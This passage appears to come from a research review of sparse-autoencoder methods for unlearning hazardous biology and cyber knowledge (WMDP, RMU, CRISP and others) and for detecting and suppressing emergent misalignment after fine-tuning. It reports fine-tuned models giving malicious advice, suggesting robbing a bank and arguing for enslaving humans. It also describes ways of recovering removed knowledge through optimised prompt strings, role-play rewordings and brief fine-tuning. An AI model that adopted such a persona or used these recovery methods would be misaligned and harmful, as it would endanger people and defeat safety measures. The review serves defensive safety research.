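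Most of these studies use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 about biology, 1,987 about computer security and 408 about chemistry. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Unlearning succeeds on this test if accuracy falls to about 25% while accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, doesn't change. Researchers need both scores because a broken model would get about 25% on each.

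The benchmark also supplies two sets of training text. The forget set contains passages close to the dangerous topic, and the retain set contains harmless passages from the same field. Some researchers use Wikipedia articles as the retain set instead, which makes it harder to preserve the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the fine-tuning method that most SAE studies try to beat. It trains a few layers of the model to minimise

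average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

Here h_new is the activation of the model being trained, and h_old is that of the original model on the same text. The direction u is random but fixed during training, and c sets the target distance along it. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless point, which leaves later layers little useful information. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

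RMU appears to disrupt the model more than it deletes knowledge. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) applied it to the chat version of Gemma 2B, and the share of questions the model answered with "A" rose from 25% to 62%. They also cite an analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations.

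### Clamping biology features

Farrell and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous knowledge, using SAE features. They worked with the chat versions of Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. A model can get a question right by luck, so they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. For Gemma 2B, that left 172 of the 1,273 biology questions.

To choose features, they discarded any that fired often on Wikipedia text (on more than 1% of tokens, for example) and ranked the rest by how often each fired on the forget set. They clamped each chosen feature to a fixed negative value whenever it fired and otherwise left it at zero.

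The first experiment targeted a single feature of Gemma 2B that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. Before the intervention, the model gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99 on one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Neither ablating the feature nor clamping it to −5 made a noticeable difference. Clamping it to between −10 and −15 began to lower the probability of A. At about −20, the model chose C with a probability above 0.99.

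Ablation probably failed because other features and the reconstruction error still represented the question. A feature for natural selection also marks a topic without containing the answer. Clamping the feature at −20 is a much larger edit. Its highest value on WMDP text was 10.88, so the clamp pushes the activation far below zero, to a value ordinary text would not produce. The result doesn't look like forgetting, because the model became certain of a wrong answer when it should have guessed if it no longer knew the right one. The clamp worked in 19 of the 24 orderings for this question, but for other features and questions it worked in anywhere from 2 to 24.

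Farrell and colleagues compared SAEs with RMU by clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and trying RMU at 27 settings. Both methods could reach similar WMDP scores. The SAE method reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, but it increased prediction error on ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve before the SAE method could match fine-tuning.

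A control experiment tested whether the features' directions mattered. Clamping uses the SAE twice, first to detect that a feature is firing and then to set the direction in which to push the model's activations. In the control, the original features still determined when to push, but the direction came from a random feature. On Gemma 2 2B, this unlearned much less and increased prediction error more, so the biology features' directions mattered. On Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE had served only as a detector, and any large enough push would stop the model from answering.

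### Deciding when to intervene

If much of the effect comes from detection, a better detector might be enough to match RMU. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this idea on the base model of Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime clamps a feature only when its activation exceeds a small threshold, which should reduce false alarms. When any of the biology features exceeds the threshold, Refusal Clamp instead clamps a single feature whose label mentions refusal.

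| Method | WMDP biology (%) | Selected MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both clamps lowered the WMDP score further than RMU, but they also lowered accuracy on MMLU, which RMU did not. Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two results by taking the part of each score above 25% and multiplying the share kept on MMLU by the share lost on WMDP. Refusal Clamp scored 0.823, RMU 0.807 and Clamp Prime 0.796. These differences are small, and the setup slightly favours the clamps because the researchers chose SAE features by contrasting dangerous biology with harmless biology, but trained RMU with Wikipedia as its retain set. RMU may therefore have learned to treat all biology as dangerous.

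The name Refusal Clamp is misleading, because the method sets the refusal feature to −500, which should make the model less likely to refuse if the feature's label is right. When the researchers attacked the clamped model with an optimised string of tokens, it produced gibberish, as the RMU model did. So the method probably works like the random directions in Gemma 2B, by detecting the topic and then disrupting the model.

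A single active token is weak evidence about what a whole question concerns. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, looks at the entire input. They scored each feature by its average squared strength on the forget set, and kept features for which this was especially high compared with the retain set. For an input x, they then calculated

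ρ(x) = tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires / all tokens in x

The developer sets a threshold that 95% of the retain set stays below. If an input exceeds it, the method clamps every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

Muhamed and colleagues tested their method on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only questions that the model answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices. The biology set had 522 such questions, on which the original model scored 100% by construction. Among the settings that kept at least 99% of accuracy on a similarly filtered set of MMLU questions, they reported the one with the lowest WMDP accuracy for each method. Their method cut WMDP accuracy to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the clamping method of Farrell and colleagues. It also scored highest on MT-Bench, a test of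 conversation, at 7.8 compared with 7.2 for RMU and 7.4 for the original model.

RMU removed about two thirds of the score above chance here, compared with about four fifths in the previous study, by Khoriaty and colleagues. The two studies used different models and question sets, but RMU's strength as a baseline also depends on how well the researchers tune it.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested the gate and the features separately. The gate mainly limited the damage that strong clamping did to general performance. With the same features and no gate, strong clamping still removed the WMDP answers but lowered MMLU accuracy. Adding the gate kept MMLU above 99% with at least comparable unlearning. Their way of choosing features also improved unlearning, with WMDP accuracy 8% lower on average than under the older method at equal clamp strengths.

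However, the MMLU questions in the biology experiment came from history, geography, computer science and human ageing, the same subjects Farrell and colleagues used. A gate that fired on every biology question, even harmless ones, would have lost almost no accuracy on this test. The method may be that broad, because it also beat RMU when the researchers picked 20 features just by searching their labels for "Biology". This experiment cannot show whether the gate would leave a student's question about cell division alone, as an ideal method would.

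A second benchmark gives better evidence of selectivity. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Harry Potter books and fan wiki pages, then tried to remove its knowledge of the books while keeping its knowledge of the wiki. Their method cut the book score from 33.9 to 1.8, while the wiki score rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU left both scores almost unchanged. The gate can evidently distinguish related texts in some cases, but Harry Potter is a very different subject from biosecurity.

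In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier on statistics of SAE features, such as how often each feature has fired so far and its highest value. When the classifier detects a forbidden topic, their system, ARIA, replaces the answer with "I don't know" instead of clamping features. They tested it on WMDP's computer security questions.

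| Model | Method | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| | RMU | 28.2 | 32.2 |
| | ARIA | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| | RMU | 25.7 | 33.4 |
| | ARIA | 0.0 | 34.5 |

A model without the hazardous knowledge would still get a quarter of these questions right by guessing. A score of zero means that ARIA refused to answer, so it is a topic filter. Its theoretical guarantee fits this description, because leaked knowledge is at most proportional to the share of forbidden inputs that the detector misses, and lost utility to the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Both bounds hold for any detector, whether or not it uses an SAE. The researchers did not compare their detector with a classifier trained directly on activations, the kind that did better in Smith and colleagues' tests.

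The SAE did help explain ARIA's mistakes. One feature behind the false alarms fired on phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget examples and have nothing to do with computer security. A developer could use that information to fix the training data.

### Guiding fine-tuning

The methods described so far don't change the model's weights, so they protect only models that the developer runs. Other researchers use the SAE to guide a change to the weights and then discard the SAE.

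*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPU, a modified version of RMU. SSPU takes the directions of the features most active on the forget set and uses them to define a "relevant" subspace, which contains every weighted sum of those directions. The features least active on the forget set define an "irrelevant" subspace in the same way. RMU pushes activations on dangerous text towards a random vector, and SSPU first projects that vector onto the irrelevant subspace. SSPU also penalises weight changes that fall outside the relevant subspace. These two changes are meant to overwrite the dangerous topic with something unrelated while altering only the parts of the weights that deal with the topic.

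The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For the SAE steering baseline, they added a large negative multiple of one feature's direction to the activations. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | WMDP cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
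| SAE steering at −200 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SAE steering at −500 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that SSPU's WMDP score is 3.2 points lower than RMU's. But random guessing would score 25%, so both methods had removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge, and a score below chance isn't further forgetting. SSPU's better scores on maths and TruthfulQA matter more. The steering baseline is much weaker than the clamps described above, because it edits the activations whether or not the feature fires. At −500, it matched RMU on WMDP by badly damaging the model.

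The comparison doesn't show whether SSPU needs an SAE. SSPU used 1,024 features, which could span up to 44% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B's activations. Restricting changes to an arbitrary subspace of that size might also have protected the model's other abilities.

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) ran that kind of control on a related method. They used LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked text over several passes. They trained a LoRA adapter to shrink the part of the activations in a chosen subspace, with extra loss terms to preserve general knowledge. At each of three layers, they built the subspace from 64 features selected for the forget set, 64 random features from the same SAE, or 64 random directions.

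| Subspace | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8 | 60.3 |

The selected features lowered the WMDP score most but also did the most damage. Across five strengths, their trade-off was not consistently better than that of random directions. Seo and Kim then repeated the training three times at a gentler setting, with features chosen from text the model was generating. Selected features and random directions ended within 0.2 points of each other on both tests. In a later run with a new SAE, the selected features lowered the WMDP score further than random directions did, to 40.2% compared with 42.6%, with about the same MMLU score. But this was a single exploratory run, and the model gave fewer valid answers when asked to write them out.

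These results weaken the case for using SAE directions in fine-tuning, but they are not conclusive. Seo and Kim's method suppresses activations, whereas SSPU redirects them, and their model works differently from Gemma. Their version of RMU also left the WMDP score at 43.1%, so the experiment did not compare the SAE method with an RMU that works.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, train a LoRA add-on to keep the chosen features quiet. They select features that fire much more often and more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set. The training then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

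- the average strength of those features on the forget set, plus a small multiple of the average strength of all features
- the squared change in activations on the retain set
- the squared change in final-layer activations on a few harmless sentences about the same field

The CRISP study compared its method with RMU and with ELM, another fine-tuning method, trying 200 settings for each. Unlike the clamping studies, it tested harmless knowledge from the same field, using high school and college questions in biology or computer science. A judge model also used AxBench's 0 to 2 scale to rate the fluency of text written about the topic.

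| Topic and model | Method | WMDP (%) | Same field (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Biology, Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |
| Cyber, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 |
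| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 |
| Cyber, Gemma 2 2B | None | 33.9 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 1.05 |
| | RMU | 28.7 | 36.0 | 44.8 | 0.64 |
| | CRISP | 27.3 | 38.0 | 46.3 | 0.81 |

In biology, CRISP kept about six points more of the harmless knowledge than RMU for a similar amount of unlearning. This is the strongest result for SAEs on WMDP, because losing harmless knowledge is the side effect that matters most to ordinary users. In computer security, the differences in same-field accuracy are too small to interpret, since that test had only about 100 questions. Across all the settings tried on Llama, the methods made similar trade-offs between forgetting and same-field accuracy in computer security.

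Ashuach and colleagues also combine all the measures into one harmonic mean, on which CRISP scores 4 to 9 points higher than RMU. But this mean gives little weight to forgetting. In computer security, the original Gemma, before any unlearning, scored higher on it than any of the unlearned versions, and the original Llama nearly matched CRISP.

The RMU models' text about viruses often became repetitive or incoherent, while CRISP's stayed mostly readable. Some of that difference could come from CRISP's third training term, a fluency term that RMU doesn't have. But a fluency term isn't enough on its own, because ELM has one and its fluency on biology was only 0.25 on Llama and 0.14 on Gemma.

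### What accounts for the gains

Plain clamping did no better than RMU, and the methods that beat RMU added either a gate or fine-tuning. The evidence is clearest for the gate, because Muhamed and colleagues turned it on and off while keeping the features the same. But a linear probe on the activations might serve as the gate just as well, and none of these studies tested one with the same clamp.

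Methods that apparently use no SAE have since produced comparable results. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that a gated edit to Zephyr 7B's activations lowered WMDP cyber accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU by less than one point. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method based on projections. On Phi 1.5 and Zephyr 7B, it scored lower than RMU on biology and computer security and slightly higher on MMLU. RMU is therefore no longer the strongest baseline, so beating it is weaker evidence for SAEs than it was in 2024.

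CRISP's advantage on harmless biology is harder to explain without the SAE. CRISP's training acts on selected features, while RMU shifts the whole activation, so CRISP plausibly does less damage to harmless knowledge. Confirming this explanation would require running CRISP's training with a difference-in-means direction or random features instead.

The SAE itself may also limit how well removal works. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, point out that training for accurate reconstruction rewards an SAE for capturing whatever varies most in the activations, and knowledge about one narrow subject accounts for little of that variation. In a Qwen model they trained on facts about invented authors, the three main directions of variation in the background text carried about 329 times as much energy (average squared size) as the three main directions left over in text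 about the authors to be forgotten.

They therefore trained an SAE to give similar features to different phrasings of the same author's facts, and different features to background text. Its best features had an average selectivity (strength on the target author relative to the background) of 24.5, compared with 1.9 for an ordinary SAE. Subtracting the ordinary SAE's features substantially damaged other knowledge, while the new SAE was competitive with RMU. Hazardous biology is a broader target than one author, so the problem may be milder there. The method also loses a main attraction of SAEs, because the developer has to train a new one for each thing to be forgotten.

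### What multiple-choice scores can hide

A model can fail WMDP without having lost any knowledge. In Seo and Kim's first experiment, the selected features brought accuracy down to 26.8%, but when the model had to write out its answers to 100 questions, it left 91% of them blank. With random directions, it left 90% blank. The multiple-choice score came from comparing the probabilities of four options, so a model that had mostly stopped responding appeared to have forgotten the material.

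Edited models can answer more questions correctly when the questions are reworded. Wang and colleagues rewrote the computer security questions in four ways, such as placing them inside a story or a role-play. With SAE steering at −200, the model scored 29.9% on the original questions and between 33% and 42% on the rewritten ones. It still had much of the knowledge, although the steering had ruined its maths. SSPU scored 25% or less on all four versions, and RMU averaged about three points more than SSPU.

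The scoring rule matters as well. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two ways of reading a model's choice. The common one shows the model the question and options, then picks the most probable letter out of A, B, C and D. The other ignores the letters and picks the answer a with the highest average log probability per token:

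(1/|a|) × log P(a | question)

where |a| is the answer's length in tokens. The two can disagree. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models in an attempt to restore what they had lost, accuracy by letter returned roughly to the original level. Accuracy by text often did not, especially for models treated with NPO, a method that trains a model to avoid the forget set.

In another test, they searched for short prompts that would make a model produce the right answer. How well RMU and NPO seemed to work depended on what counted as success, so a developer who looked at only one measure could be misled. When the model only had to prefer the correct letter to the other three, both methods seemed to have removed little. When the correct letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, both seemed very effective. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still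 seemed to work, but success was more likely after NPO than in the original model.

Tests that try to recover the knowledge can have the opposite flaw and understate unlearning. One common attack places the same optimised 100-token string before every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, while the answers to 55% of the biology questions take up only about 1,430, so the attack could in principle supply the answers itself. To show that this is a real risk, they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on that copy. The string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that model had not undergone unlearning.

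The same concern applies to an experiment in which Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the WMDP biology test itself for 10 rounds. The RMU model's score rose quickly, while their gate, switched on after the training, slowed the recovery. But the training taught the model the answers, so the RMU result doesn't show that the knowledge had survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite stronger evidence from earlier work, in which training on only five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five harmless passages could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

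## Experiments on misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove, and it can also teach a model bad behaviour that nobody intended. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests but misbehave on ordinary questions, while models trained to accept jailbreaks do the reverse.

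An SAE could show what fine-tuning changed inside the model, which is hard to guess from a dataset of faulty code. It could also supply an edit that stops the bad answers. A developer might need an SAE for only one of these tasks.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

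The researchers asked the model 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they searched for the highest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This gave a final list of 10 features.

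The most effective feature ranked tenth by increase in strength. In web text, it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain or a sarcastic adviser would plausibly give bad car advice, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the new data, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Supporting this, amplifying the toxic persona feature in the original model made it better at predicting each of the bad-advice datasets.

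The feature also worked as a warning sign. In the main comparison, its increase in strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature grew stronger at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The SAE helped Wang and colleagues find the cause of the misbehaviour. They say they made faster progress with it than with simpler ways of studying activations, although they did not report a controlled comparison. When they repeated the ranking using only the training data, without the questions that reveal the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A developer who read through those 100 features could therefore have spotted them before knowing what to test for.

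A cause could also be found without an SAE. The paper describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a difference-in-means vector from misaligned and aligned answers and found that removing that direction made several misaligned models behave better. In OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, the cause was sometimes visible in the written reasoning, where the model described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since the misbehaviour was already known, simple to reproduce and the result of a short fine-tuning run.

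### Suppressing the feature or training again

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona direction from the misaligned models' activations on every token almost completely stopped misaligned answers in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the model trained on bad legal advice. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) puts the overall reduction from SAE steering at around 85%. The subtraction is a fixed shift, so applying it did not require the SAE.

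Wang and colleagues also tried simply fine-tuning the misaligned insecure-code model on good examples, for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5%. According to OpenAI's summary, about 120 examples of secure code were enough.

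Retraining on a small amount of good data suppressed the misbehaviour better than steering with the toxic persona feature. It required no SAE, and no edit had to run afterwards. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed somewhat above its original level. Health advice therefore seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading without fully undoing the original fine-tuning. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their starting level even after 180 steps.

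Retraining does not always work this well. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) used Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts images. One round of fine-tuning on harmless data lowered its average misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, which was still a larger improvement than dense steering produced.

### Features that fine-tuning weakened

OpenAI later suppressed misalignment much better by looking at the features that had become weaker. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) used the same SAE and found that the feature that had weakened most fires most strongly at the start of the assistant's reply and, in web text, responds to practical explanations. Turning this "assistant persona" feature back up reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Other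 features also reduced misalignment but made the text less coherent.

This brings SAE steering close to the results of retraining. The SAE helped find the feature, since the researchers were not looking for anything about the assistant's role. However, they did not compare SAE steering with a dense vector pointing from the misaligned model's average activation to the original model's. That vector might have restored the same behaviour, so the result does not show that suppressing the misbehaviour requires an SAE.

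### Attributing answers to features

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires a copy from before the problem appeared, and the features that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead compared good and bad answers from the same model. They collected 35 pairs of answers from a model trained to give bad health advice, each pair containing an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt.

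For each feature, they estimated how much its direction had contributed to an answer:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation on a prompt token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. The first factor shows whether moving the activation along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely, and the second shows how far the activation lies along that direction compared with the average.

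If g · d is −0.2 and (a − ā) · d is 3, the attribution is 0.6. Returning the activation to its average position along d would then raise the loss by about 0.6, making the misaligned answer less likely. The researchers averaged the attribution over the prompt and subtracted the value for the aligned answer. A feature therefore scores highly only if it is present and pushes the model towards the misaligned answer more than towards the aligned one.

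They tested the top 100 features by steering. More of these features could increase or reduce misalignment than of the 100 whose activation changed most, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. This agrees with the finding by Guo and colleagues that gradients predict the effects of ablation better than statistical scores do.

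The top feature in both experiments, named "provocative", was the same. It fires on heated political argument, and amplifying it made the model's text aggressive and extreme. Amplifying it in a separate, aligned model increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate agreement by 40%. Few people would have guessed that the two problems shared a feature, so this is a good example of an SAE suggesting a cause.

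The formula uses only a direction and not the SAE's encoder, so researchers could apply it to any list of directions, even without an SAE. The SAE supplied about two million candidate directions that people could try to interpret. The experiment did not compare suppression using these features with dense steering or retraining.

### Replications on open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partly replicated OpenAI's result with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, computed a dense vector from the change in average activation, and looked for SAE features with directions similar to that vector. The matches included features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Ablating 10 features at one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them,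 and the text stayed coherent.

Here, the SAE helped people interpret a change that the dense vector had already captured. Each feature explained little of that change. Among the features the researchers highlighted, the closest to the dense vector had a cosine similarity to it of 0.134 for Llama and 0.141 for Qwen. Squaring these shows that about 2% of the vector's squared length lies along the feature in each case. Many of the features also became stronger in a model trained on good medical advice, though usually by less. The researchers did not test whether subtracting the dense vector would suppress the misbehaviour better than ablating the 10 features.

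Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and three kinds of bad training data. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, which helps to exclude changes caused by the subject. Like OpenAI, they found features that could suppress misalignment when their activations were increased again. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from models trained on bad medical advice.

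| Model | Feature turned up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.92 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74 | 2.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50 | 1.25 |

These are the best results from a larger set of candidates. The test had only eight questions, each sampled 30 times, so Gemma's 1.25% means three misaligned answers out of 240. The interventions worked less well on models trained on bad security advice, and they did not reduce the number of incoherent answers. The study had no dense baseline for suppression.

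It did have a useful control for the tests of causing misalignment. Randomly chosen features from the 200 whose strength had changed most almost never made an aligned model misbehave, whereas 20% of the features chosen for their meaning did. So the labels helped the researchers choose features, though most of the chosen ones failed. The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect. Success at causing misalignment also did not guarantee success at suppressing it, since the strongest features for Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across all three subjects.

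Vetter and colleagues then looked for where these features came from by searching a million web pages for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned without also making them incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same pages did, with up to 10.42% of answers misaligned and less than 10% incoherent. The SAE features reflected relevant subject matter, but not everything in the training data that produces the behaviour.

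### Blocking the change during training

Instead of repairing a misaligned model, a developer can try to prevent the problem while fine-tuning it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced one way to do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. A person first examines a set of directions and chooses those that represent unwanted concepts. During every training step, the method removes the part of each activation that lies along them:

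h′ = h − Σ (h · d)d

The sum runs over the chosen directions d, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The model then has to learn the task without using those directions. After training, it runs without the deletion. SHIFT used a similar idea to stop a classifier from relying on gender.

Casademunt and colleagues reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. They found directions both with SAEs and with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which activations vary most. Both methods reduced misalignment, so an SAE was not necessary. Principal components take much less compute to find because there is no SAE to train. An SAE may still make it easier to choose directions if its features are more readable, since a principal component can mix several concepts.

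Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of deletion, much like the one that Deng and colleagues used against language switching. They identified 20 SAE features that could cause misalignment in a good model and reduce it in a bad one. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to minimise

fine-tuning loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f − f₀)²

where f is the strength of a feature in the model being trained, f₀ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For features that weaken as misalignment develops, f and f₀ change places. The penalty is therefore zero unless a chosen feature moves in the harmful direction.

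Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. This share fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers above the SAE reduced misalignment by a similar amount, from 38% to 3%, with almost no loss of coherence.

The same 20 features also worked with other kinds of bad training data. Across six datasets, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, but it also increased the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the training task by about 4%. That task was to give bad advice or write faulty code, so the method had to let the model learn one bad behaviour while preventing it from spreading.

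BLOCK-EM gave a better trade-off than several simpler methods, including dense steering during training and a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Penalising random SAE features, or features chosen only because their strength had changed most, worked much less well. This is some of the strongest evidence for using SAE features for suppression. However, the researchers did not apply their penalty to dense directions. They also steered the model after training, using both SAE features and linear probes, but reported only the better result, so the two cannot be compared.

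When training continued for several passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. This happened even with the later layers frozen, and a new search at the same layer found other features that could control misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. The original 20 features were therefore important to the behaviour, but the model could also learn it through other features.

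### Persona vectors and training data

Dense vectors can also represent bad character traits, as in the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To compute one for "evil", a developer asks the model the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be helpful. The persona vector is the difference-in-means vector between the two sets of answers. Subtracting it after training can suppress the trait. To prevent the model from learning the trait, the developer instead adds the vector during training and leaves it out afterwards. Because the vector already makes the model more evil, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

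Kaczér and colleagues compared this with other defences on Qwen 2.5 7B. One was an inoculation prompt, an instruction to be evil that is present only during training. Another added 5% harmless examples to the training data. The researchers chose examples whose answers were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned one, and removed refusals because those made the model less coherent. The table shows results, in percentages, for training on bad medical advice. The last column measures how well the model learned that narrow task, so a high figure means the defence did not interfere with learning.

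| Defence during training | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Incoherent answers elsewhere | Bad medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 11.21 | 51.73 |
| Penalty for departing from original predictions | 1.58 | 0.54 | 35.77 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.75 | 4.75 | 52.47 |
| Persona vector | 0.17 | 1.88 | 29.67 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.48 | 10.62 | 52.35 |

Over four datasets, the persona vector reduced misalignment by an average of 96.6% and the selected harmless examples by 94.3%. Neither method needed an SAE. Kaczér and colleagues point out that both reductions are larger than the 85% they attribute to OpenAI's SAE steering, but the studies used different models and graders. Comparisons with BLOCK-EM's 93% need the same caution. BLOCK-EM tested dense preventive steering but not selected harmless examples, so its SAE penalty still needs to be compared with one of the strongest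 alternatives.

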